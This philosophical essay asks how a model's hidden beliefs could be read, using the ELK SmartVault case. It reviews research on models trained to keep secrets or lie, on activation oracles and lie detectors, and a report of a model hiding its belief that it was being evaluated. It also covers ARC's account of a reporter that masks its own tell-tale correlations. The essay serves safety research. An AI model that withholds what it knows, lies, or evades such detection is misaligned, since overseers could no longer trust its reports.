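According to the most popular theories of content, what a state means depends partly on the system's surroundings, so access to the network alone can't settle it. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a person on Earth and a duplicate on a planet with a different liquid that looks and behaves like water mean different things by "water". By the same reasoning, two identical predictors might represent diamonds in one world and a perfect imitation in another. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment, or settling for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. For the vault, narrow content such as "the hard, clear stone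 on the pedestal" might be enough to reveal a theft, though it wouldn't reveal a swap for a fake that nobody could tell from the original.

### Right answers that never come out

If knowing and saying are separate states, there should be cases in which a model's internal states favour the right answer and its output doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases in three small language models. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question with a set of candidate answers, and a scoring method S that uses the model to rate each candidate, the degree of knowledge is

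K = (right–wrong pairs in which S rates the right answer higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is 1 if a scoring method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. An external method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, including the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. An internal method may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a clearly higher average K on them than every external method.

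Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. Their internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma, a model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The candidates were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised K to 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" at the top, although the model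 never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms for the probe than for the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the test also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%.

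This is good evidence for existence, the assumption that some internal feature carries the fact, and it supports the claim that a model can have information that it doesn't output. But the definition compares the probe with every possible external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three, so a better one might close some of the gap. The practical gain was also small. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's default answers, to 23.7%.

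The probe also can't rate an answer until it is given one. It reads the model's response to the suggestion "Volvo Buses", and the model may have had no state with that content until someone made the suggestion. Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Chalmers distinguishes between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. In a neural network, the weights would encode a standing belief and the activations a judgement the system is making now. A representationalist can therefore say that Gemma's weights stored the fact and that the question alone failed to activate it. But the experiment detects the stored belief only through what the model is disposed to do when prompted, which is the kind of evidence a dispositionalist would cite.

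### Models that keep secrets

The case for separating knowledge from speech needs models that withhold information, because a model that fails to recall something isn't lying. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues built such models in 2025, and *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used them as test subjects. Twenty of the models play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Others adapt their answers to the user's gender but deny knowing it. A third kind follows coded instructions in its prompt and never reveals them.

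Karvonen and colleagues tried to extract the secrets with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It works as follows:

1. The target model processes a prompt, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They give the oracle a question in plain English, preceded by some placeholder words.
3. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add one of the recorded activations to the oracle's own.
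4. The oracle answers the question.

If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the target's, step 3 replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The recorded activation keeps its direction but takes on the length of the one it joins, so activations from different places in the target arrive at a comparable strength.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target's original version. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts and predicted nearby words. The training data included no activations from a model with a secret. The oracle still named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For the coded instructions it scored 59%, against 52%. The best purely behavioural method was to write the beginning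 of the user's message, such as "The secret is...", and let the model complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

An activation oracle is close to the reporter in the ELK problem, and its success with secrets supports the existence assumption. An experiment that attached different oracles to the same models gives clearer evidence about independence, the assumption that the feature carries the fact whatever answer the reporter gives. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to each hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each model's activations. The oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" became the worst at finding "leaf". For models that gave hints and had trained only on the guessing game, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with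 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

The target's activations didn't depend on which oracle was reading them, so the information was there whether or not the oracle reported it. This supports the claim that the information is independent of the reporter when the reporter is attached to a finished model, but not when it is trained together with the predictor. Bersia and Gaintseva also used a probe to show that the word could still be decoded from inside the oracle that failed to output it. The reporter then has latent knowledge of its own, and eliciting it would require a second reporter.

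Their probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else, but this may not show that the target models represented the word. The same trained models supplied both the training and the test examples, so a probe could have learned to recognise each model instead of its word. The oracles provide better evidence, since they had to produce the word itself. They still recovered it well from the hinting models when those models wrote uninformative text, which makes it less likely that the oracles worked out the word from the hints. Recovery was weaker for models trained to refuse.

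### Whose knowledge the reporter gives

An oracle is itself a language model, so a correct answer might come from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using forerunners of the activation oracle. They began with an existing benchmark of questions such as which currency the United States uses. A trained reader with access to the target's activations averaged 64% when both were versions of Llama, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the reader has learned anything about the target's knowledge.

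They then taught the target model facts that the readers did not know, about invented people with invented foods and countries, and confirmed that it had learned them. The readers answered none of the questions about these people correctly. In a variant with real foods and countries, they shuffled the facts so that a person's name no longer hinted at the answers. A reader's answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. The target had never learned the unshuffled facts, but they fitted the reader's own expectations about names.

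In the most telling test, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by teaching the invented facts to the reader and not to the target. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the target had not learned the facts. The trained reader gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but even those guesses would have relied on the reader's own training, because only the reader had learned the options.

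Like the human simulator, these readers often failed to report the target's beliefs, but they answered from their own beliefs instead of a human's. Such a reader can look like a direct translator whenever its beliefs agree with the target's.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on their oracles, which had trained on more varied tasks. They used shuffled facts about invented people and gave the target only a name. The oracles built from openly available models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and one built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. No oracle had seen the facts, so at least part of this success must have come from the target. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which had learned the facts and answered open questions with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance when the same questions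 called for a yes or no. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, it isn't obvious that these models had beliefs about the people for an oracle to report.

Tests on tasks closer to safety work found further problems. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles give vague answers and make things up when pressed for detail. Many of their apparent successes may come from reconstructing the text near an activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traced one poor result to a bias toward answering "no". Asked whether a model was being sycophantic, an oracle scored 50%, no better than chance, because it nearly always said "no". But the probability it gave to "yes" was usually higher when "yes" was correct. Ranking cases by how strongly it favored "yes" over "no"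 put a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

Bauer and colleagues also made oracles more reliable by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only when at least eight of the responses agreed. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time in the 19.4% of cases that met this threshold. Asking the oracle how sure it is works much less well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compares five measures of confidence, of which the oracle's own report was the worst and a forced choice between answers the best. Checking for agreement helps filter out answers the oracle invents at random, but it can't detect a reporter that consistently answers from its own beliefs.

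### When nobody has planted the fact

In all these experiments, the experimenters could check the answers. Gekhman and colleagues had a database of facts, and whoever trained a model to hide "moon" knew the word. The experimenters used known answers to design the reporter as well as to grade it. Gekhman and colleagues chose the layer for their probe by its score on known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues tried two wordings of each question and kept the better one. The owner of the vault can tune a reporter this way for visible thefts but not for hidden ones. The secrets were also easy to express, since "moon" is an ordinary word in the vocabulary of the target, the oracle and the experimenter. The results therefore provide little evidence about translatability, or about whether a feature has one definite meaning when no human word fits it.

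Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to make the hidden beliefs more realistic by training 13 models to hold beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney verified the beliefs by reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four lie detectors tested did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on truths). Cooney attributes part of that success to the verification method, which favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Testing a belief detector requires knowing what the model believes, and Cooney had to find that out with another belief detector, reading the chain of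 thought.

Natural language autoencoders appear to avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so nobody has to supply the correct description. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If the report is right, these cases are much closer to ELK than a planted word is, because nobody trained the model to hide the belief.

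It is hard to know whether such a description is right. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other models. The descriptions were informative enough that another model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet more than three quarters of the claims in the descriptions either had no support in the original text or contradicted it. For a sentence about a singer's stage name and real name, one autoencoder produced several different real names, all invented. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders with the same method, such inventions became more common as the reconstructions improved. A false detail can still help to reconstruct the right activation, so training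 may reward it.

Lek and colleagues checked the claims against the text the model had read, not against what the model believed. This is a sensible test for invented names, but latent knowledge is often absent from the text. A correct report that a model thinks it is being tested would count as unsupported if nothing in the text mentioned a test. If a description of the predictor's activations during a hidden theft said "the diamond is gone", it would conflict with the video whether the description was accurate or made up.

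## The case that knowledge is a pattern of dispositions

If dispositionalism is right, reading a network's activations is at best an indirect way of finding out what it knows. The activations matter only because they help explain and predict what the network would do.

### Acting as if something were so

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote two influential definitions of belief. According to Robert Stalnaker (1984), to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. According to Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990), a person believes something if and only if, given their desires, needs and outside circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Neither definition requires the believer to speak. In *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, Richard (2013) argues that Marcus's account fits well with the idea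 that people believe states of affairs rather than things that, like sentences, can be true or false.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call accounts like these narrow, because they mention only behaviour and dispositions to enter other mental states. Wide accounts add dispositions to have conscious experiences. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) defends a wide account. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge, for example, tends to offer a beer to a thirsty guest, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. The dispositions that people associate with a belief form a stereotype, and having the belief means matching that stereotype well enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even sincere inner agreement with a sentence isn't enough, since people sometimes agree with sentences they don't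 understand.

The two kinds of account can lead to different conclusions about whether a machine has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on the narrow kind, even a simple program that learns by trial and reward could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goal. On Schwitzgebel's account, a system without conscious experience lacks part of the profile and is at most a borderline believer. This difference matters little to the vault's owner, who needs to hear about the theft whether or not the predictor would feel surprised to see the diamond again. It matters more to the wording of ELK, which forbids only answers that a model "unambiguously" knows are worse, because a borderline believer might never know anything unambiguously.

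### Neither yes nor no

Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to friends and defends him to her husband, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes she is afraid, and she sees through his excuses. In some moods she would admit to a therapist that she thinks he smokes. What does she believe at work, when she isn't thinking about him?

Schwitzgebel, who made up the case, answers that she is between believing and failing to believe. She is quite sure of one thing in some situations and quite sure of the opposite in others, which is different from being 60% confident. Someone who knew all her dispositions could still be unable to classify her, but would have nothing more to find out, because there is "no internal chalkboard" on which the belief might be written.

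In such cases, the best description can depend on why one is asking. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ellen, says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses words such as "anarquista" for men. It is fair to say that she believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about grammar, but not if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

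Schwitzgebel considers the easy handling of these cases an advantage of dispositionalism over representationalism. Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. The advantage looks small if an internal representation may play only part of a belief's role, as Schwitzgebel allows.

A better argument for dispositionalism comes from cases in which someone has the inner state without the dispositions, or could have the dispositions without the inner state. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) imagines that a future brain scanner finds a stored sentence in Andi's head meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi would guess three feet if asked, would assume that a six-foot giraffe was not a newborn, and would be surprised to hear the truth from a zookeeper. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would deny that she has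 the belief, whatever the scanner found. Many representationalists could agree, because the stored sentence plays none of a belief's usual role. They are more likely to object to the opposite case, in which aliens act, talk and feel exactly as if they valued one metal over another, but nobody knows what is inside them. Schwitzgebel says that the aliens do value that metal more, and would say so even if they turned out to be solid balsa wood.

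### Latent knowledge as a mismatch

Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but tells a guest who asks for one that he has none, because he wants to keep it. A dispositionalist can still say that Joe has the belief, because a disposition produces behavior only when nothing interferes. Joe's wish to keep the beer interferes with his disposition to say that it is there, but he will go straight to the fridge when the guest leaves.

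For a dispositionalist, a system has latent knowledge when what it is disposed to say fits one state of affairs and its other dispositions fit another. A dispositionalist can therefore accept ELK's central idea that a system can know something it doesn't report.

If knowledge is a pattern of dispositions, there is no single inner item for a reporter to read out. Schwitzgebel asks how many beliefs he has about the number of planets. He believes that there are eight, and presumably that there are fewer than nine, but does he also believe that there are fewer than 127? There should be a definite list of beliefs if they are stored items, whereas patterns of dispositions overlap, and the descriptions gradually become less apt. The same question applies to the predictor, whose forecasts might fit "the diamond is gone", "the diamond is not on the pedestal" and "the diamond is more than a metre from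 the pedestal" about equally well. An honest reporter would then be summarising a pattern, and more than one summary could be accurate.

Joe's deviation occurs only when he has a reason to hide the beer, while Geraldine's occurs throughout her life. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule can separate excused deviations from the rest. A system like Geraldine would give wrong answers without unambiguously knowing better, so it would pass under the literal statement of the ELK problem.

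### A planner that sees only the video

The SmartVault is a hard case for this restatement because its actions reveal so little. The planner scores only the predicted video, so when a lockout and a hidden theft look the same on video, its choice between them cannot depend on where the diamond is. Because the system acts on how the diamond looks, it doesn't act as if the diamond were there or as if it were gone.

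The system may still know that the diamond is gone. Schwitzgebel cites the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's example of Geronimo, who may believe his aunt is arriving at the station and still stay at home because he doesn't want to meet her. A belief affects action only through desires to which it is relevant. A planner whose goals concern only the video has no use for the fact that the diamond is gone, so evidence of its knowledge has to come from situations in which that fact would change the video.

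The predictor's forecasts for such situations are dispositions too. The table compares some invented examples with the forecasts of a predictor that follows the crude rule that the pedestal will keep looking as it does now.

| Change after a hidden theft | Forecast that fits "the diamond is gone" | Forecast from the crude rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone resets the camera's memory | The camera shows an empty pedestal | The camera shows a diamond |
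| The owner adds a second camera on separate wiring | The new camera shows an empty pedestal | The new camera shows a diamond |
| The thief used a painted screen, and it later tears | An empty pedestal shows through the tear | A diamond shows through the tear |

After a lockout, a good predictor would forecast a diamond in all three situations. The forecasts distinguish the lockout from the hidden theft, which the original video could not do. The predictor has these dispositions even if nobody resets the camera or tears the screen, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Some theorems show that one can recover a model of the world from an agent's behaviour, but the dispositionalist doesn't need them here, because on this view a rich enough pattern of such forecasts amounts to knowing.

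The three examples are not equally good evidence. A predictor trained on one camera has no output for a second camera, and training it to produce one might create the disposition instead of revealing it. The reset is easier to test, since the owner can add it to the sequence of actions and see what video the predictor generates. But a wrong forecast might show only that the predictor hasn't learned how resets work.

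A cleverer theft would leave fewer such dispositions. If the thief swaps the diamond for a fake, resetting the camera reveals nothing, and the owner would have to think of another check, such as a jeweller's inspection. If no change that the predictor can forecast would ever expose the swap, a dispositionalist has little reason to say that the predictor knows about it. A representationalist could still say that it does, if an internal state records the swap. If the planner also scores plans on these extra forecasts, its search will favour thefts that neither the reset nor the inspection would expose. These hypothetical checks therefore have the same weakness as the real sensors that Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on.

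### Whose dispositions count

The discussion so far covers only the predictor's forecasts, but the verdict changes if one also considers the planner or the reporter. The predictor's forecasts fit the theft, while the planner's choices ignore the diamond. If the reporter is a human simulator, it firmly answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the combined system begins to resemble Geraldine.

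An appendix to the ARC report makes the separation exact. The predictor computes a set of numbers, z, that encodes what is happening, and the reporter answers questions by reading z. Each has its own parameters, here θ for the predictor and φ for the reporter:

predicted video = f(earlier video, actions; θ)

answer = r(question, z; φ)

The predictor computes z using only θ. Suppose training turns the reporter into a human simulator by changing φ and leaves θ fixed. The reporter's answers change, but f still gives the same output for every input, including plans that end with a reset or a torn screen. Training a human simulator therefore changes the dispositions of the predictor-with-reporter but not those of the predictor.

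It seems best to count only the predictor's dispositions, just as we would say that a diplomat whose interpreter mistranslates her still knows what she meant to say. Counting the combined system's dispositions would also be odd, because worse answers from the reporter would make it less clear that the system knew better, and so less clear that it had failed. ELK should therefore require the reporter's answers to fit the predictor's forecasts. This requirement is harder to state under joint training, which can change θ too. Christiano and colleagues think a jointly trained reporter would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour.

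Training for that fit may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters whose answers form suspicious patterns across many cases. In their example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, which it has a 1% chance of doing. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory. People can see this but don't know that it gives a 49% chance of corrupting the camera. Under these plans, the diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. People think tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, so the human simulator splits the reassuring videos between them, reporting tampering in 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in 25%. It reports both in only 0.5% of cases, whereas independent events would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, and these reports aren't negatively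 correlated.

The correlation would expose the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues describe how a bad reporter could hide it. The reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that people would find odd, and adjust the answers to cancel them. This might take less computation than honest translation. A reporter can thus learn to produce the right pattern of answers without using what the predictor has computed about the diamond.

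### One belief behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure how far a single belief accounts for a system's responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for nine language models, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a hidden-role game was a werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go.

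They asked for 16 outputs for every case. Three were estimates of probability, given as a number, a range and a verbal rating. The other 13 were decisions, many of which posed the same choice in different terms. For example, a model might have to decide whether to screen a patient if the rule was to screen at a 20% or greater chance of disease, whether to screen if a missed case was four times as bad as a needless screening, or whether to take a bet that would win four points or lose one. An agent that simply maximised its expected score would answer all three the same way.

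Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief. (This z is unrelated to the predictor's.) If pⱼ is the probability that the model answers "yes" to decision j, they assumed that

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0

A stronger belief must therefore make "yes" more likely, while αⱼ and βⱼ determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability estimates and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

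They also tested how much of this predictive power survives if one knows only the probability that the model states as a number. Writing c for the share of pairs in the right order, they computed

(c from the stated probability − 0.5) / (c from all the other answers − 0.5)

If the stated probability gave 0.86 and all the other answers gave 0.90, the ratio would be (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 90%. The ratio was over 90% for the best models. On these tasks, capable models' stated beliefs agree well with their choices.

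Smolin and Wilder motivate their method with interpretationism, but a dispositionalist can also use their results, which concern how a model would respond to many different prompts. One of their checks comes close to measuring latent knowledge, because it tests whether a model's decisions carried information about the true answer that the inferred belief had missed. For highly capable models, the average amount of missed information was small, below 5% on their relative measure. Smolin and Wilder needed the true answers to compute this, and the vault's owner doesn't have them in the cases that matter.

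The study doesn't test for the mismatch in the SmartVault. Like the platypus questions, it relies entirely on answers to prompts, and a human simulator could also give coherent answers. Exposing the simulator would require comparing its answers with the predictor's forecasts. The models also had no evident reason to hide anything.

The question of whose dispositions count arises even for a single network. In another of the study's experiments, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief may therefore belong to a network together with the text it has just produced, and another copy of the network that wrote different reasoning may not share it.

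### What lies behind the dispositions

Salt dissolves in water because of its chemical structure, and the predictor's forecasts about resets and torn screens must likewise depend on something in its weights and activations. The main objection to dispositionalism is that whatever the forecasts depend on is the real knowledge, and that anyone who finds it will have found a representation. *Against dispositionalism* defends a theory of this kind, in which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are.

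Definitions like Stalnaker's give another reason to consider what happens inside the believer. They explain belief in terms of desire, so they are circular if they also explain desire in terms of belief. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that a behaviourist can avoid this circularity with a standard logical technique, provided that the definitions may refer to the internal causes of the dispositions.

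Schwitzgebel can accept that dispositions have internal causes. He would even consider identifying a particular person's belief with whatever underlies the relevant dispositions in that person. But the cause need not be a single item, or have the same form in everyone who shares the belief. One part of the predictor might produce the right forecast after a reset, and another part might produce the right forecast about a torn screen, with no shared state that means "the diamond is gone". If the forecasts were right across enough situations, a dispositionalist would say the predictor knew the diamond was gone, while a representationalist would have to find one content spread over several mechanisms or deny that it knew.

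Schwitzgebel treats it as an empirical question which of these possibilities is true of a given system, and the same applies to a given network. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he writes that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found a structure that people have whenever they hold a certain belief. Until then, he thinks it premature to commit to any account of how minds store information. The objection establishes that something inside the predictor explains its forecasts, but not that it has the form representationalists expect.

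Nobody can run the predictor on every possible reset, inspection and torn screen, and a solution to ELK is allowed to add only a little computation. A reporter that reads the predictor's internal states might therefore be the only practical way to learn what it would forecast. So a dispositionalist has as much reason as anyone to look inside the network, but would judge a reading by the forecasts it implies. If a probe indicates that the diamond is gone, the predictor should forecast an empty pedestal when the owner adds a reset to the plan.

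## The case that knowledge depends on the best interpretation

To identify a predictor's beliefs, someone has to work out which set of beliefs makes the best sense of all its forecasts about resets and torn screens. Interpretationists hold that this set simply is what the predictor believes.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who must learn a completely unknown language by watching its speakers and what happens around them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that no translation would be uniquely correct. His student Donald Davidson adapted the exercise in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), where the interpreter must work out what speakers believe as well as what their words mean.

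Working out what a speaker means and working out what they believe depend on each other. Suppose a stranger says "blig" whenever a diamond comes into view. The word may mean "diamond", or it may mean "glass" and the stranger can't tell the two apart. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which has the interpreter assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats these assumptions as two principles, coherence and correspondence. If an interpretation made the stranger wrong about nearly everything to do with diamonds, it would be hard to see why those beliefs were about diamonds at all.

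David Lewis (1974), in a paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, posed a broader problem. He supposes that someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and asks what these facts imply about Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. The all-knowing investigator is only a device for asking which facts determine the others, not how anyone could find them out. Lewis answers that a correct interpretation of Karl must fit six principles of common sense, at least approximately.

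| Principle | What an interpretation of Karl should say |
|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
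| Manifestation | He is disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether one states them in his language or one's own |

Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his evidence and behaviour, and to interpret his language afterwards. At the first stage, Lewis treats speech as just more behaviour. Davidson starts with the sentences that a speaker holds true. Lewis's order suits the predictor better because the predictor has no words of its own, and the only sentences in the system are the reporter's, which are in doubt.

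### Patterns and natural properties

Daniel Dennett puts fewer conditions on a correct interpretation. Starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971), he developed what he later called the intentional stance, which involves treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he holds that to believe something is simply to be reliably predictable in this way, where the best interpretation includes that belief.

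Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* that beliefs are more than a convenience for the person making the predictions. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea more exact with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is nearly a row of black bars, describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots takes fewer bits. Naming one dot takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots add about 90. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. He thinks beliefs are patterns of this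 kind in behaviour, about as real as centres of gravity, and calls the view "mild realism".

A predictor could therefore have beliefs that people fail to notice. Dennett points out that the bars would be very hard to spot if someone rewrote the same dots as a string of hexadecimal digits.

Lewis requires an interpretation to respect Karl's evidence and give his words suitable meanings, as well as predict his behaviour. In later work, Lewis also gave weight to naturalness, preferring contents built from properties that mark real similarities among things. Suppose one interpretation says that Karl wants diamonds, and another says that he wants things that are diamonds until 2050 and glass afterwards. Both predict the same behaviour today. Lewis can reject the second because it gives Karl's desire a less natural content, while Dennett can object only that it is a clumsier way to make predictions.

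Naturalness seems to help with ELK, because "the diamond is gone" is a more natural content than "a person watching would think that the diamond is gone". But even a natural content can be hard to translate when the predictor's network is enormous, so naturalness could make the direct translator correct without making it easier for training to find.

### Whether AI systems qualify

Under interpretationism, an AI system has beliefs and desires only if they explain its behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some versions of the theory imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Dennett avoids this by requiring that attributing beliefs to a thing explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

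Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models meet the interpretationist's conditions. One doubt is that a system that only produces text can't do enough to show complex goals. They reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs. They also cite experiments in which models played economic games, including one where a player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had been the player responding to them.

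Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried about instability. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see a single goal behind it. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe. In the second case the model would have latent knowledge, but this explanation needs support from something besides the unstable answers. Otherwise, an interpreter could excuse any incoherence as lying. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. They think the question is easier for representationalists, because researchers can see everything inside a model.

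Language models that keep records and make plans are a stronger case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent in a simulated town whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they wanted. Little besides that goal connects its many conversations.

The vault's predictor is in one respect easier to interpret than Karl. An interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires together, and can always make a wrong guess about a belief fit his behavior by assuming an odd desire. Since training rewarded the predictor for accurate video, an interpreter can treat that as its only goal and ask which beliefs would lead to its forecasts.

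### The reporter as interpreter

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski describes ELK as a problem of this kind. Demski prefers to imagine one limited agent, Alice, judging the beliefs of another, Bob, rather than an all-knowing interpreter who could compare a speaker's beliefs directly with reality. Describing an all-knowing interpreter requires assuming what form reality takes, and the theory of meaning then depends on that assumption. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, so if she is mistaken about the world she will misjudge Bob.

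They also need a shared language. "Left" depends on which way the speaker is facing, while "west" does not. Demski sees the reporter's job as translating the predictor's private way of describing its observations into a language that people share. This leaves open what makes such a translation good or bad.

*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) offers an answer by replacing the interpretation of Karl at one moment with a scheme that covers everyone of Karl's kind at all times. The scheme maps a person's total physical state to that person's beliefs and desires, much as a reporter maps the predictor's internal state to an answer. ELK then becomes the problem of training a reporter that agrees with the best scheme for the predictor. An interpretationist can accept this version without supposing that any one pattern of activations means "the diamond is gone".

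### Charity towards the teacher

The reporter's only feedback comes from a human teacher, which creates a difficulty peculiar to interpretationism. Under the crudest form of the principle of charity, we should credit others with our own beliefs. If a diamond has been stolen but the video still shows it, the teacher believes that it is there. Crude charity implies that the predictor believes this too, which is what the human simulator would report.

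Interpreting the teacher charitably has the same result. The reporter has to learn what the teacher means by "the diamond is there". If we assume that the teacher is always right, the sentence must mean something that is true whenever the teacher says it. "A person watching would think that the diamond is there" fits every label, even the mistaken ones, because it turns the teacher's errors about the diamond into true statements about what a person would think.

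A representationalist can say that the human simulator ignores a fact inside the predictor. An interpretationist seems to have no such fact to appeal to. If beliefs are whatever the best interpretation attributes, and the teacher decides which interpretation is best, it is unclear what the human simulator could be wrong about.

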